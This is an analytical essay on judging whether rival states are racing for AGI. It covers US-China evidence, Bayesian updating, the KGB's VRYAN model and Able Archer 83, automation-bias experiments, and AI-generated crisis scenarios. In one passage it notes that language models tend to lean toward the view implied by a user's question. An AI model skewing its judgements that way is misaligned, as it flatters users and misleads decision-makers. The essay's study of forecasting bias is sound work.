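Some American claims that China is racing to build AGI have had very little evidence behind them. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and one of its members told Reuters that China was racing towards it. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found no evidence for the member's claim in the commission's 793-page report, which mentioned AGI only in recommending that America race to build it.

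China's official wording on AI changed in March 2026, when the new Five-Year Plan called for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", as translated in AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). But the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which handles many tasks without necessarily matching people at all of them. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post, points out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". By August, the think-tank report *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) judged that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but did not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.

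In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop unintended goals during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?") repeated the warning on 27 November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called the original article's language on existential risk the strongest in an outlet this authoritative, though the article doesn't call for a slowdown. The post also quotes President Trump as saying on 20 November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of their meeting adds little detail.

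It's hard to know which way the *Qiushi* article should move an estimate. Leaders who fear losing control of AI may hold back. But leaders who worry about an intelligence explosion probably think extremely powerful AI is possible, and that belief is also a reason to race.

The physical evidence has changed too. ChinaTalk's sceptic argued in 2025 that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. Horinger now has about 113,000 chips running on one campus, though they are weaker than Nvidia's and probably serve many customers. On balance, the evidence still suggests that the government mainly wants AI to be widely used, but less clearly than in early 2025. Several of China's leading AI companies also openly pursue AGI.

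### How Chinese writers read Washington

Chinese accounts of American aims use similar kinds of evidence. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), says the United States treats AI as an important tool of national security. Zhou also says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promoted Stargate, a $500 billion data centre programme, to consolidate America's lead. Stargate began as a private venture by OpenAI and its partners, so Zhou is treating a company's project as a sign of state intentions, much as the Jamestown Foundation does with Alibaba.

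Zhou also sees signs of deep disagreement within the US government over who controls AI. The military reportedly used generative AI to select targets in Iran, while the Defense Department labelled Anthropic, a leading American AI company, a "supply chain risk". An American analyst who treats "China" as a single actor with one plan could likewise account for its internal divisions. ChinaTalk's debate ends with a criticism of its own question on this ground, since China's founders, investors and officials want different things.

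These readings affect policy. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China less dependent on foreign technology. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets that phrase through an article in the Central Party School's journal, which describes American chip subsidies and an American programme called "Project Genesis" as unconventional means of competing for industrial dominance. Trivium takes this to mean that Chinese officials should feel free to use stronger tools too. Chan describes an earlier example of the same process, in which American export controls pushed Beijing to prioritise self-sufficiency in chips. An American who sees only the resulting chip programme may well take it as proof that China was racing all along.

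### Questions that someone can score

Nobody can score the forecast "China intends to race for AGI", because no agreed event would show whether it was right. ChinaTalk's believer and sceptic accept most of the same facts but disagree about what they mean. Forecasters therefore replace the question with a proxy, such as spending, chip purchases or speeches.

| Proxy question | How the answer could be yes without a race | How it could be no despite one |
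|---|---|---|
| Will the state announce more than $50 billion for AI this year? | The money is for robots, hospitals and chip factories | It goes through companies or secret budgets |
| Will the country's companies buy a million AI chips? | Popular chatbots need them to serve their users | Export controls block the purchases |
| Will a senior leader call for AGI in a speech? | The term may mean general-purpose AI | The leaders stay quiet to avoid alarming a rival |

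A system could have excellent Brier scores for predicting a rival's announcements, purchases and speeches and still be wrong about the rival's intentions. Inferring intentions from these events is a separate judgement that is never scored.

Sometimes a rival state hasn't yet decided what to do. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, writes that in July, as Xi promoted Chinese open models to the world at a conference in Shanghai, regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced ones. Chinese lab leaders at the conference reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The lab leaders may have been hiding something, the regulators may not have told them, or the regulators may have had nothing to tell. If the regulators hadn't decided, a forecaster could at most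 have given the probability of each outcome.

### What a data centre says about intentions

Suppose a government starts with a 30% estimate that its rival is racing for AGI, and then learns that the rival is building several huge data centres. A racing state would very probably build them, say with a 90% chance. But a state that wanted AI in every factory and phone would need data centres too, say with a 75% chance. The build-out is therefore 0.90/0.75 = 1.2 times likelier from a racing state. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update the estimate:

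new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A 30% chance equals odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 0.51, or a probability of 34%, so the news raises the estimate by only four points.

An analyst who considers only how well the data centres fit a race may judge that a racing state is four times as likely to build them as one that isn't racing. The odds that the state is racing then rise to 1.71, a probability of 63%. If a needless sprint would be as bad as falling behind, the threshold for sprinting is 50%, so this mistake alone would lead the analyst to favour sprinting instead of holding back.

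Accurate forecasts of the data centres don't prevent the error. In this example, the chance of a build-out before the news is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 75%, or about 80%. A system that gave that forecast would be right about the data centres, and the analyst could still wrongly infer 63% from its success.

Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio from past cases, because there is no record of states that did and didn't race for AGI. Someone has to choose it, as the KGB had to choose weights for the computer model it used in the 1980s to judge American intentions. Language models may not help much, because in the Freeciv tests they often adjusted their forecasts by the wrong amount, as a forecaster would by using a likelihood ratio of four when the right one is 1.2.

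The release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can fit very different intentions. A November report on the website of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls it "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". Zhou presents it as China opening its technology to the world. In Chan's account, Chinese companies give models away to win users, including developers who can't or won't pay American prices. If all three motives would lead to the same releases, an analyst can't tell from the releases which one is at work. The report also finds that China has begun to make money from the models. On that reading, closing the best models would fit the strategy just as well as keeping them open.

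Better evidence would be something a state is unlikely to do unless it is racing. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a radical centralisation of resources and a change in public tone. If centralisation has a 60% chance under a racing government and 15% otherwise, the likelihood ratio really is four, and seeing it would justify the rise from 30% to 63%. Not seeing it would lower the estimate to 17%. China's leading AI companies were still competing independently in 2026, which points away from a government race.

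### Secrecy, false signals and shared mistakes

That fall to 17% assumes that outsiders would notice the centralisation. If a racing government could hide it half the time, outsiders would see it in only 30% of cases, and not seeing it would lower the estimate only to 26%. Not seeing centralisation is therefore weaker evidence against racing when a rival is better at hiding it.

Some of the gaps in the evidence come from the rivalry. In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission visited China for the first time in seven years and couldn't arrange many of the meetings it wanted. Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news report, calls the commission hawkish. It quotes the analyst Denis Simon, who says Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy and sees little to gain from letting technology executives speak frankly to its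 members. Outsiders can't tell from a refusal to meet whether a country is hiding that it is racing or avoiding a hostile report. Inspections under an agreement could fill some of these gaps, but forecasters must work without them for now.

A rival can also plant false signals, most easily through speeches. Bick and Potter argue that analysts should take leaders' long-term aims more seriously, since Chinese calls for self-reliance in chips, which many dismissed in the 2010s, turned out to be sincere. But they warn that leaders often lie about what they are about to do. Just days before invading Ukraine, Vladimir Putin told the German chancellor that he would pull back troops. This is a problem for AI forecasters, whose best results are on short-range questions, where a leader's words are least reliable.

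Planted news reports can also mislead a forecast. *Qiushi* describes forged audio of politicians that spread across borders in 2026, and false content that quickly stirred up opinion in several countries. A planted story does the most damage when a system counts repetition as confirmation. Suppose ten outlets repeat one story about a data centre, and a system treats each report as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Together the reports multiply the odds by 6.2 and raise the estimate from 30% to 73%. Counting the story once would give the correct estimate of 34%, or 30% if the story is known to be false.

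Prediction markets can also be manipulated, especially when few people trade on them, because a modest sum can then move the price. Suppose a manipulator pushes the price of "the rival will speed up" from 20% to 40%. An AI forecaster that averages its own 20% estimate with the market price now gives a forecast of 30%. An official sees the risk rise in both the market and the AI forecast, although nothing has happened except the purchase. In a busy market, better-informed traders can profit by pushing the price back. A market on a secret AI programme may have few such traders, and those who know the most may not be free to trade.

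Consulting several AI forecasters helps only if they make different mistakes. Many use the same few language models, search the same news and look at the same market prices. If each of n forecasts has a typical error of s, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If five systems are each typically off by 20 points and their errors are uncorrelated, their average is off by about 9 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by about 18, so the other four systems add almost nothing, even though their close agreement would look reassuring.

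### Will better forecasting end surprise?

Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, argues that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but will not end strategic surprise. The main obstacle is data. Governments often can't collect the data they need, and legal limits and secrecy rules restrict how they use what they have. Adversaries can corrupt that data or use AI to feed governments false signals. People will still misread good information or distort it for political ends. Brenner concludes that nobody should rely on AI for judgement.

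The best AI forecasters had improved enough to match top humans by 2026, which bears out the prediction about short-term forecasting. Their improvement also suggests that the warning about judgement was too broad, because many of the contest questions couldn't be answered with a formula and required forecasters to weigh conflicting evidence.

The results are much weaker evidence of how well forecasts anticipate surprises. Each contest question came from someone who had already thought of the event, and most were settled within months using public information. An AI could write thousands of questions to cover more possibilities than a human staff could, but it would still lack the private information that often decides the answer. In late 2021 American intelligence correctly predicted a large Russian attack on Ukraine, but Bick and Potter note that it did so only after obtaining specific intelligence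 on Moscow's plans. Putin's long public essay that summer had caused alarm but had not convinced analysts that an invasion was imminent.

They also describe failures that better reasoning might have prevented. Russian officials had signalled their aims before the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the intervention in Syria in 2015, but American analysts gave too much weight to precedent and too little to Putin's willingness to take risks. An AI forecaster that starts from the base rate could easily repeat this mistake. However, the language models in the Middle East study rated American strikes on Iran as likely the day before the strikes began, though the military build-up was public.

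Even perfectly calibrated forecasts would leave some surprises. A government that watches 50 independent dangers, each with a 2% chance of happening in a given year, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one that year. It would help if forecasts gave a higher probability to the danger that is about to happen, but that usually requires information the rival is trying to hide. A long record of accurate forecasts about decisions that governments had tried to conceal would be the strongest evidence against Brenner, and the public contests don't provide one.

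The political distortion that Brenner describes can also persist with better forecasting. Someone has to judge how much more likely a racing state is to build a new data centre than a state that isn't racing, and a minister who already wants to race has a reason to prefer an estimate of four times to one of 1.2 times.

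## What happened when the KGB used a computer model to judge American intentions?

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began running a computer model meant to warn of an American nuclear attack. It was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret review that the US government released in part in 2015, is the fullest public account of the model. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials. Censors have blacked out many of its sources on the model, so outsiders can't judge how good those sources were.

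### A score out of 100

VRYAN scored the Soviet Union's combined military, economic and political strength on a scale that fixed the United States at 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, and they wanted 70 for a margin. Below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

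Military and economic specialists reportedly built the model on a database of 40,000 weighted elements, based on the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received results once a month. Some in the KGB had expected the score to rise as Soviet technology improved, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

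Such a score depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviet Union has 90% of America's military strength and 30% of its economic strength. If the two count equally, the score is 60, which is safe. If the economy counts three times as much as the military, the score is 45. If it counts six times as much, the score is about 39, and the KGB has to warn the Politburo, even though neither country has changed.

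A bigger problem was that VRYAN measured capability, and the KGB used its score to judge intentions. Its analysts did this by assuming that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack. The model was built because of that assumption and couldn't test it. There was already some evidence against it, since the United States had been far ahead in nuclear weapons through the late 1940s and the 1950s and had not attacked.

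The score could therefore have been accurate even if the warning was wrong. The Soviet economy really was falling behind. The Advisory Board thought an accurate model would also have shown that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. Better data would have made the KGB more certain of Soviet weakness, but it would not have revealed American intentions.

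The most alarming claim about VRYAN is that the Soviet Union would have launched a pre-emptive attack within weeks of falling below 40. The claim appears in the Board's report beside blacked-out text, so its source is unknown. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and said the model's influence on the Politburo was unclear.

### Watching the blood banks

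In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made watching for signs of a strike one of the KGB's top priorities. Historians usually call this effort Operation RYAN. It is easily confused with the KGB's similarly named computer model, which scored the balance of power rather than watching for an attack.

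In February 1983, Moscow sent KGB offices in NATO countries a directive on what to look for. It estimated that only seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike, so it wanted a report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new. The tasks included checking blood banks' stocks and watching the heads of churches and banks, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German files with commentary. A later catalogue listed 292 indicators, some concerning the White House car park.

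None of the political officers working on these requests in the KGB's London office believed that an attack was near. In the summer of 1983, two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and that the office might be partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that officers had to report alarming information even when they doubted it.

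The best-documented examples come from March 1984. The KGB's London office sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise. The information came from a British newspaper, but KGB field reports customarily gave no specific source. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. The office also reported a local appeal for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list of warning signs, and Moscow praised that report as especially interesting. The Advisory Board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which made them more worried.

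A long list of indicators produces alarms even in peacetime. By 1986 East German intelligence estimated it could cover 226 of the 292. If each of those had a 2% chance of appearing in an ordinary month for innocent reasons, independently of the others, four or five would appear in a typical month, and only about one month in every eight years would have none. An official told only about the indicators that appeared would see new signs of war almost every month.

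Compulsory reports could have helped, because a report of finding nothing is also evidence. But the KGB's London office often missed the two-week deadline, and officers learned from Moscow's praise for the blood-donor story that they should find something.

The KGB recognised some of these problems. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a visit by Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, to the Stasi, East Germany's security service. Shapkin said that the indicators still needed revising and warned against being deceived by the sheer number of Western military measures. He wanted to keep only the indicators that were indispensable for a surprise attack. But an indispensable step can also be routine. For example, NATO would need working radio links to launch an attack, but it also needs them every day.

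Some of the information was wrong, and some may have been planted. Warsaw Pact sources said the Pershing II, a new American missile due in West Germany, had a range of 2,500 kilometres, enough to threaten Moscow. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites. The FBI noted that in some double-agent operations, American agencies had passed on material that could suggest the United States was able and willing to strike first. If that material reached the people running RYAN, it would have added to their fear of an American attack.

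### Able Archer 83

Every year NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November. Relations were already tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing all 269 people on board, and the new American missiles were due within weeks. That year's exercise used new release procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness to a general alert. Some American aircraft reportedly taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

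According to the Advisory Board, the Warsaw Pact's response was unprecedented in scale. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The Soviets used helicopters to move nuclear weapons from storage to delivery units. From 4 to 10 November they suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to gauge how worried they were. It thought some forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike launched under cover of the exercise.

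In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) uses archives from across the former Warsaw Pact to make the fullest case that war was not close. An East German report written before the exercise described its script in detail and said that the nuclear part did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business, although it had held an emergency session over the airliner. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said that the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention.

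Miles also points to a false alarm on 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed it, and the General Staff accepted his judgement straight away. Commanders who expected an attack at any moment would probably have taken longer to accept it.

Miles also argues from dates. He writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, when a frightened military would be least likely to relax. But according to the Board, flights were suspended until the 10th and the alert was lifted by the 11th. Sources also differ on the dates of the exercise itself. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) reprints a letter that uses a US Air Force report to correct the historian Gordon Barrass, who had given the dates as 2 to 11 November.

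Testimony from former Soviet officials also needs care. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former deputy chief of the General Staff, said in 1991 that Gordievsky's story was a self-serving falsification and that nobody had considered war imminent. But the Board cites a 1984 report in which Akhromeyev called war "imminent" and compared the situation to the weeks before the Nazi invasion. At least one of these statements is misleading, or someone misreported him. Gordievsky also had reasons to exaggerate the importance of his information, and nobody has found the urgent telegrams he described from the week of the exercise.

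The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The Board did not claim that the Politburo had considered striking first, and Miles accepts that Soviet leaders feared falling behind and worried about an accidental war. There is strong evidence of a long-running Soviet fear of American superiority, some evidence that parts of the military were nervous that week, and almost none that the leaders came close to ordering an attack. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, so this assessment could change.

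### Did the model cause the fear?

Miles and the Board also disagree about how developed the computer model was. The Board says a working model existed in 1979. Miles calls RYAN a fledgling research project that could not have driven any decision in November 1983. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made.

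The Board and Miles are probably describing different systems. The Board's model scored the balance of power using mostly Soviet data. Miles's East German files concern the joint search for signs of attack, which East Germany did not begin in earnest until 1985, according to Schaefer and colleagues. The Board's model could have been running while the joint search was still being planned. Gordievsky separately described a large computer model that weighed military, economic and psychological factors, though he placed it in the defence ministry. His description gives some support to the Board's account, but it doesn't confirm the thresholds or the scores.

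No public document shows that a VRYAN score changed a Soviet leader's mind. The score of 45 dates from 1984. The Board gives no score for November 1983, and no RYAN report from that month has become public. A 1988 American intelligence estimate said only that it was "possible" that the model's results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

The order of events suggests that the model mostly gave form to a fear its makers already held. They designed it in the 1970s to detect when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to attack, so they believed in that danger before they had a single result. By 1980 Soviet leaders were already warning publicly of war, in response to American weapons plans and the collapse of détente. They had also lived through the German surprise attack of 1941. Still, a monthly number falling towards a fixed line could have made an old worry feel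 urgent. The Board suspected that it appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers. (How far leaders defer to machine advice is a question for the next section.)

### The view from Washington

American analysts may have made the opposite mistake. In an official estimate in May 1984, they wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States, but admitted that they had inadequate information about how those leaders thought. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike. He knew the idea was preposterous, but the Soviets didn't have his knowledge of American intentions.

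Miles thinks the estimate was right. Even if it was, the Board's main complaint holds, that the analysts defended a single conclusion without weighing what would follow if it were wrong. The Board wanted them to give each explanation of Soviet behaviour two weights, one for its probability and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. If wrongly dismissing a real Soviet fear would have been nine times as harmful as wrongly taking a fake one seriously, then by the rule given earlier for a sprint, the United States should have acted as if the fear was real at any probability above 10%.

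During the exercise, Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, learned of the Soviet air alert and recommended leaving American readiness unchanged. A matching American alert was the kind of sign that RYAN's watchers were looking for. The Board called his recommendation fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told him what the Soviet alert might mean.

### An error that satellites could correct

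Americans had badly misjudged the Soviet Union before, without a computer model. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that it might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Then the first spy satellites returned photographs, and by September 1961 the official estimate was 10 to 25 launchers.

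The missile gap was an error about capability, and a missile on a launch pad is something a camera can see. Analysts had filled a hole in the evidence with what Soviet factories might be able to build, and the photographs filled it with what they had built. No photograph could have corrected VRYAN in the same way. Pictures of American missile silos would have confirmed that the United States was strong, which the KGB already knew, and the KGB would have gone on reading that strength as a motive. (Correcting the error didn't end the build-up it had encouraged, either. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.)

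### What a modern forecaster would repeat

An AI forecaster can consider several motives without a built-in rule that a stronger rival will attack, and some systems already argue against the expected answer as a routine step. But an official can reintroduce that rule through the choice of question. "Will the rival's computing power pass 60% of ours this year?" is a good question about capability. An official who treated a yes as a warning that the rival is about to sprint would repeat the KGB's mistake, even if the forecast was accurate.

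Selective inputs could also recur. A system told to search for signs that a rival is preparing to speed up will find some, just as the London officers did. Murphy's forecaster has some protection against this because it has to write down the evidence on both sides at every step. It would have less if a ministry fed it reports from the ministry's own intelligence officers, because those reports would reflect whatever pressure the officers were under. The forecaster might also count one story twice, first from a newspaper and then from a secret cable based on the newspaper.

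A language model could also catch that kind of error. It can compare a cable with thousands of news stories in minutes and flag "strategic" information that newspapers had already published. It can also look up how often British towns appeal for blood donors. It has no career to protect, although language models tend to lean towards the view implied by a user's question. Developers can test for this bias in a way nobody could with a KGB officer who wanted to please Moscow, by asking about the same evidence in neutral and alarmed wording and comparing the probabilities.

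VRYAN's worst weakness was the lack of feedback. It produced a score instead of a probability, so nobody could compare its record with events, and a month without an attack didn't contradict a warning that the conditions for one were closer to being met. Each quiet month was still some evidence against a planned attack. Suppose a Soviet leader began with a 50% belief that the United States was planning a first strike, and thought a government with such a plan had a 50% chance of carrying it out in any given year. Two years of peace should have cut that belief to 20%. Soviet leaders may have revised their beliefs in a similar way, since the Board thought the Kremlin began to reconsider in late 1984 probably mainly because the expected attack hadn't come.

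AI forecasters get feedback on every question that resolves, which is a large improvement, but that feedback doesn't test beliefs about a rival's motives. A programme based on a mistaken belief about those motives can continue after the evidence for the belief has gone. The RYAN reports published by Schaefer and colleagues continue until April 1989, more than a year after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap the Pershing II.

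## How do leaders respond to machine forecasts and simulated crises?

Nobody outside the Soviet archives knows whether VRYAN's falling score changed a leader's mind. But how much weight officials give a machine forecast can decide what a government does. Suppose an official puts the chance that a rival will speed up at 30%, then reads an automated forecast of 60%. Weighting the two equally gives 45%, which is below the 50% threshold for sprinting when the two possible losses are equal. If the official gives the forecast four times as much weight as their own judgement, the same evidence about the rival gives 54%, which favours a sprint.

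Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after the Patriot missile system misidentified aircraft and its operators left it on automated settings. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

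### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested. Some rounds included no advice.

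Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

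The curve is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because it includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. It's also unclear how much trust would have been appropriate. The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was correct, so it was right only about half the time, but participants had no way to know that. Participants had answered just 53% of the practice questions correctly, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training.

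Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the first survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture.

The public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. The researchers suspect that military training explains the gap but say they can't prove it. The groups also differed in that the cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took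 the test three years earlier.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than over-trust. This figure is probably inflated, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. In those rounds, a cadet who had correctly identified the aircraft and kept that answer would count as having rejected the AI's correct advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them.

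The cadets' result is encouraging, but identifying an aircraft is very different from judging a forecast. A minister given a 60% forecast about a secret programme can't check it directly, as the cadets could check the AI's answer by looking at the wings and tail. The test also covered only the mistake of acting on bad advice. It didn't cover failing to act because the machine gave no warning, which a government that relies on automated warnings could easily do.

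Better forecasts may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 100 forecasts and its users catch 15, so five get through. If a better system makes only 10 errors, but its users trust it more and catch just three, seven get through. The risk may be greatest for officials who ask an AI forecaster what a rival's leaders intend after it has been right about elections and budgets for years.

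### Experienced officials

Fewer experiments have involved people with long careers in national security. In 2023, the think tank CSIS ran two crisis games with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience. The games, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, simulated a dispute between two fictional nuclear powers over a smaller state. The designers randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, and the other was told that the rival's AI capability was unknown.

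The difference had no statistically significant effect on how the players responded to the crisis. Most combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, and nobody relied on military options alone. In discussion, the group that didn't know the rival's capability emphasized diplomatic contact more, because they worried that a machine on the other side might misread their moves.

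The games had only about 15 players in each group, so they could have detected only a very large effect. On a yes-or-no choice, even a gap of 30 percentage points between groups would usually not have been statistically significant. The games also tested how people respond to a rival's AI, not to advice from their own AI.

### Synthetic foresight

Johnson (2026), in *GenAI and synthetic foresight at the brink*, argues that generative AI could mislead leaders in a way that older forecasting tools could not. Forecasting estimates how likely an event is, while foresight imagines what might happen, likely or not, so that planners can prepare for it. Generative AI can do both at once by producing a vivid account of a crisis with a probability attached. Johnson calls this synthetic foresight and fears that leaders will come to treat an imagined scenario as a prediction, and then as a guide to action.

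One danger he describes is that extreme scenarios become thinkable. Suppose a system writes 500 simulated crises a week for a planning staff, and 2% of them end in nuclear war. The staff will read ten detailed accounts of nuclear war every week. The system's estimate is still 2%, but the staff may start to plan as if such a war were a normal outcome of a crisis.

Johnson also expects AI systems to interpret ambiguous acts as hostile. When Iran retaliated for American strikes in 2025 by attacking a US base in Qatar, it planned the attack to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised this as restraint. An AI, he suggests, might have labelled it aggression. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by showing models the reports available at the time. The worry has some support from the study of the 2026 Middle East war, in which models did worse on political signalling than on economic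 shocks.

The most serious danger is that a simulated crisis shapes a real one. Johnson illustrates this with a fictional confrontation over Taiwan in 2028. An American system called Starfire gives an 82% probability of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. Some officers think the Chinese are only holding a drill, but the admiral in charge decides he can't take the risk. American forces go on alert and disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system classifies this as preparation for an attack and puts the chance of an American strike at 91%. China mobilises its missile brigades, and Starfire raises its forecast to 95%.

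Starfire's last update, from 82% to 95%, is too large because it counts China's reaction to Starfire's own warning as independent evidence that the warning was right. The update multiplies the odds of an attack by about four. Under Bayes' rule, that would be justified only if China were about four times as likely to mobilise when planning an attack as when not. But China would probably mobilise after an American alert in either case, because it would fear being attacked. If the chance of mobilisation is 95% when China plans to strike and 85% when it is merely afraid, the forecast should rise only to 84%.

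Johnson's case rests on theory, earlier research on intelligence failures and two fictional crises, not on observations of leaders using such a system. He wrote the scenarios with the help of ChatGPT and other language models, partly to show how these systems portray a crisis, and he acknowledges the criticism that their stories lean towards escalation. So the fact that both crises spiral out of control isn't evidence that a real one would. Still, the mechanism could operate under ordinary leaders, since it needs two governments that react to warnings and two systems that don't account for the effects of their own forecasts.

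### Could AI make leaders more restrained?

The political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they think AI could help leaders in a crisis by analysing data without emotion and working out an opponent's possible motives. They want it to complement human judgement and not replace it, partly because it can't feel fear or trust, which drive the people it is analysing.

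A leader who fears attack can easily forget that the other side may be afraid too. In Johnson's Taiwan story, an AI that listed the reasons a frightened China might have for mobilising its missiles would have given the doubting officers some support. Holmes and Wheeler's case is also mostly theoretical and doesn't really contradict Johnson's. The same language model could produce a single alarming number or a list of innocent explanations, depending on what officials ask for. The disagreement is over which of these they will ask for in a crisis, and whether they would believe a reassuring answer.

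A workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, offers a little evidence on how leaders respond to machine advice. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes how experts on technology and the region worked through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They were offered a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military options and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room. The AI's advice became one more opinion to consider, and the discussion slowed down.

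Johnson cites the exercise as a case of leaders delaying their decisions, but the participants were outside experts, not leaders. The assistant was also hypothetical and new to them, so it is unsurprising that they questioned it. Officials who had used a real system daily for three years might behave very differently. Chivvis and Kavanagh recognise that overconfidence in AI could push a group towards a single view, and one participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

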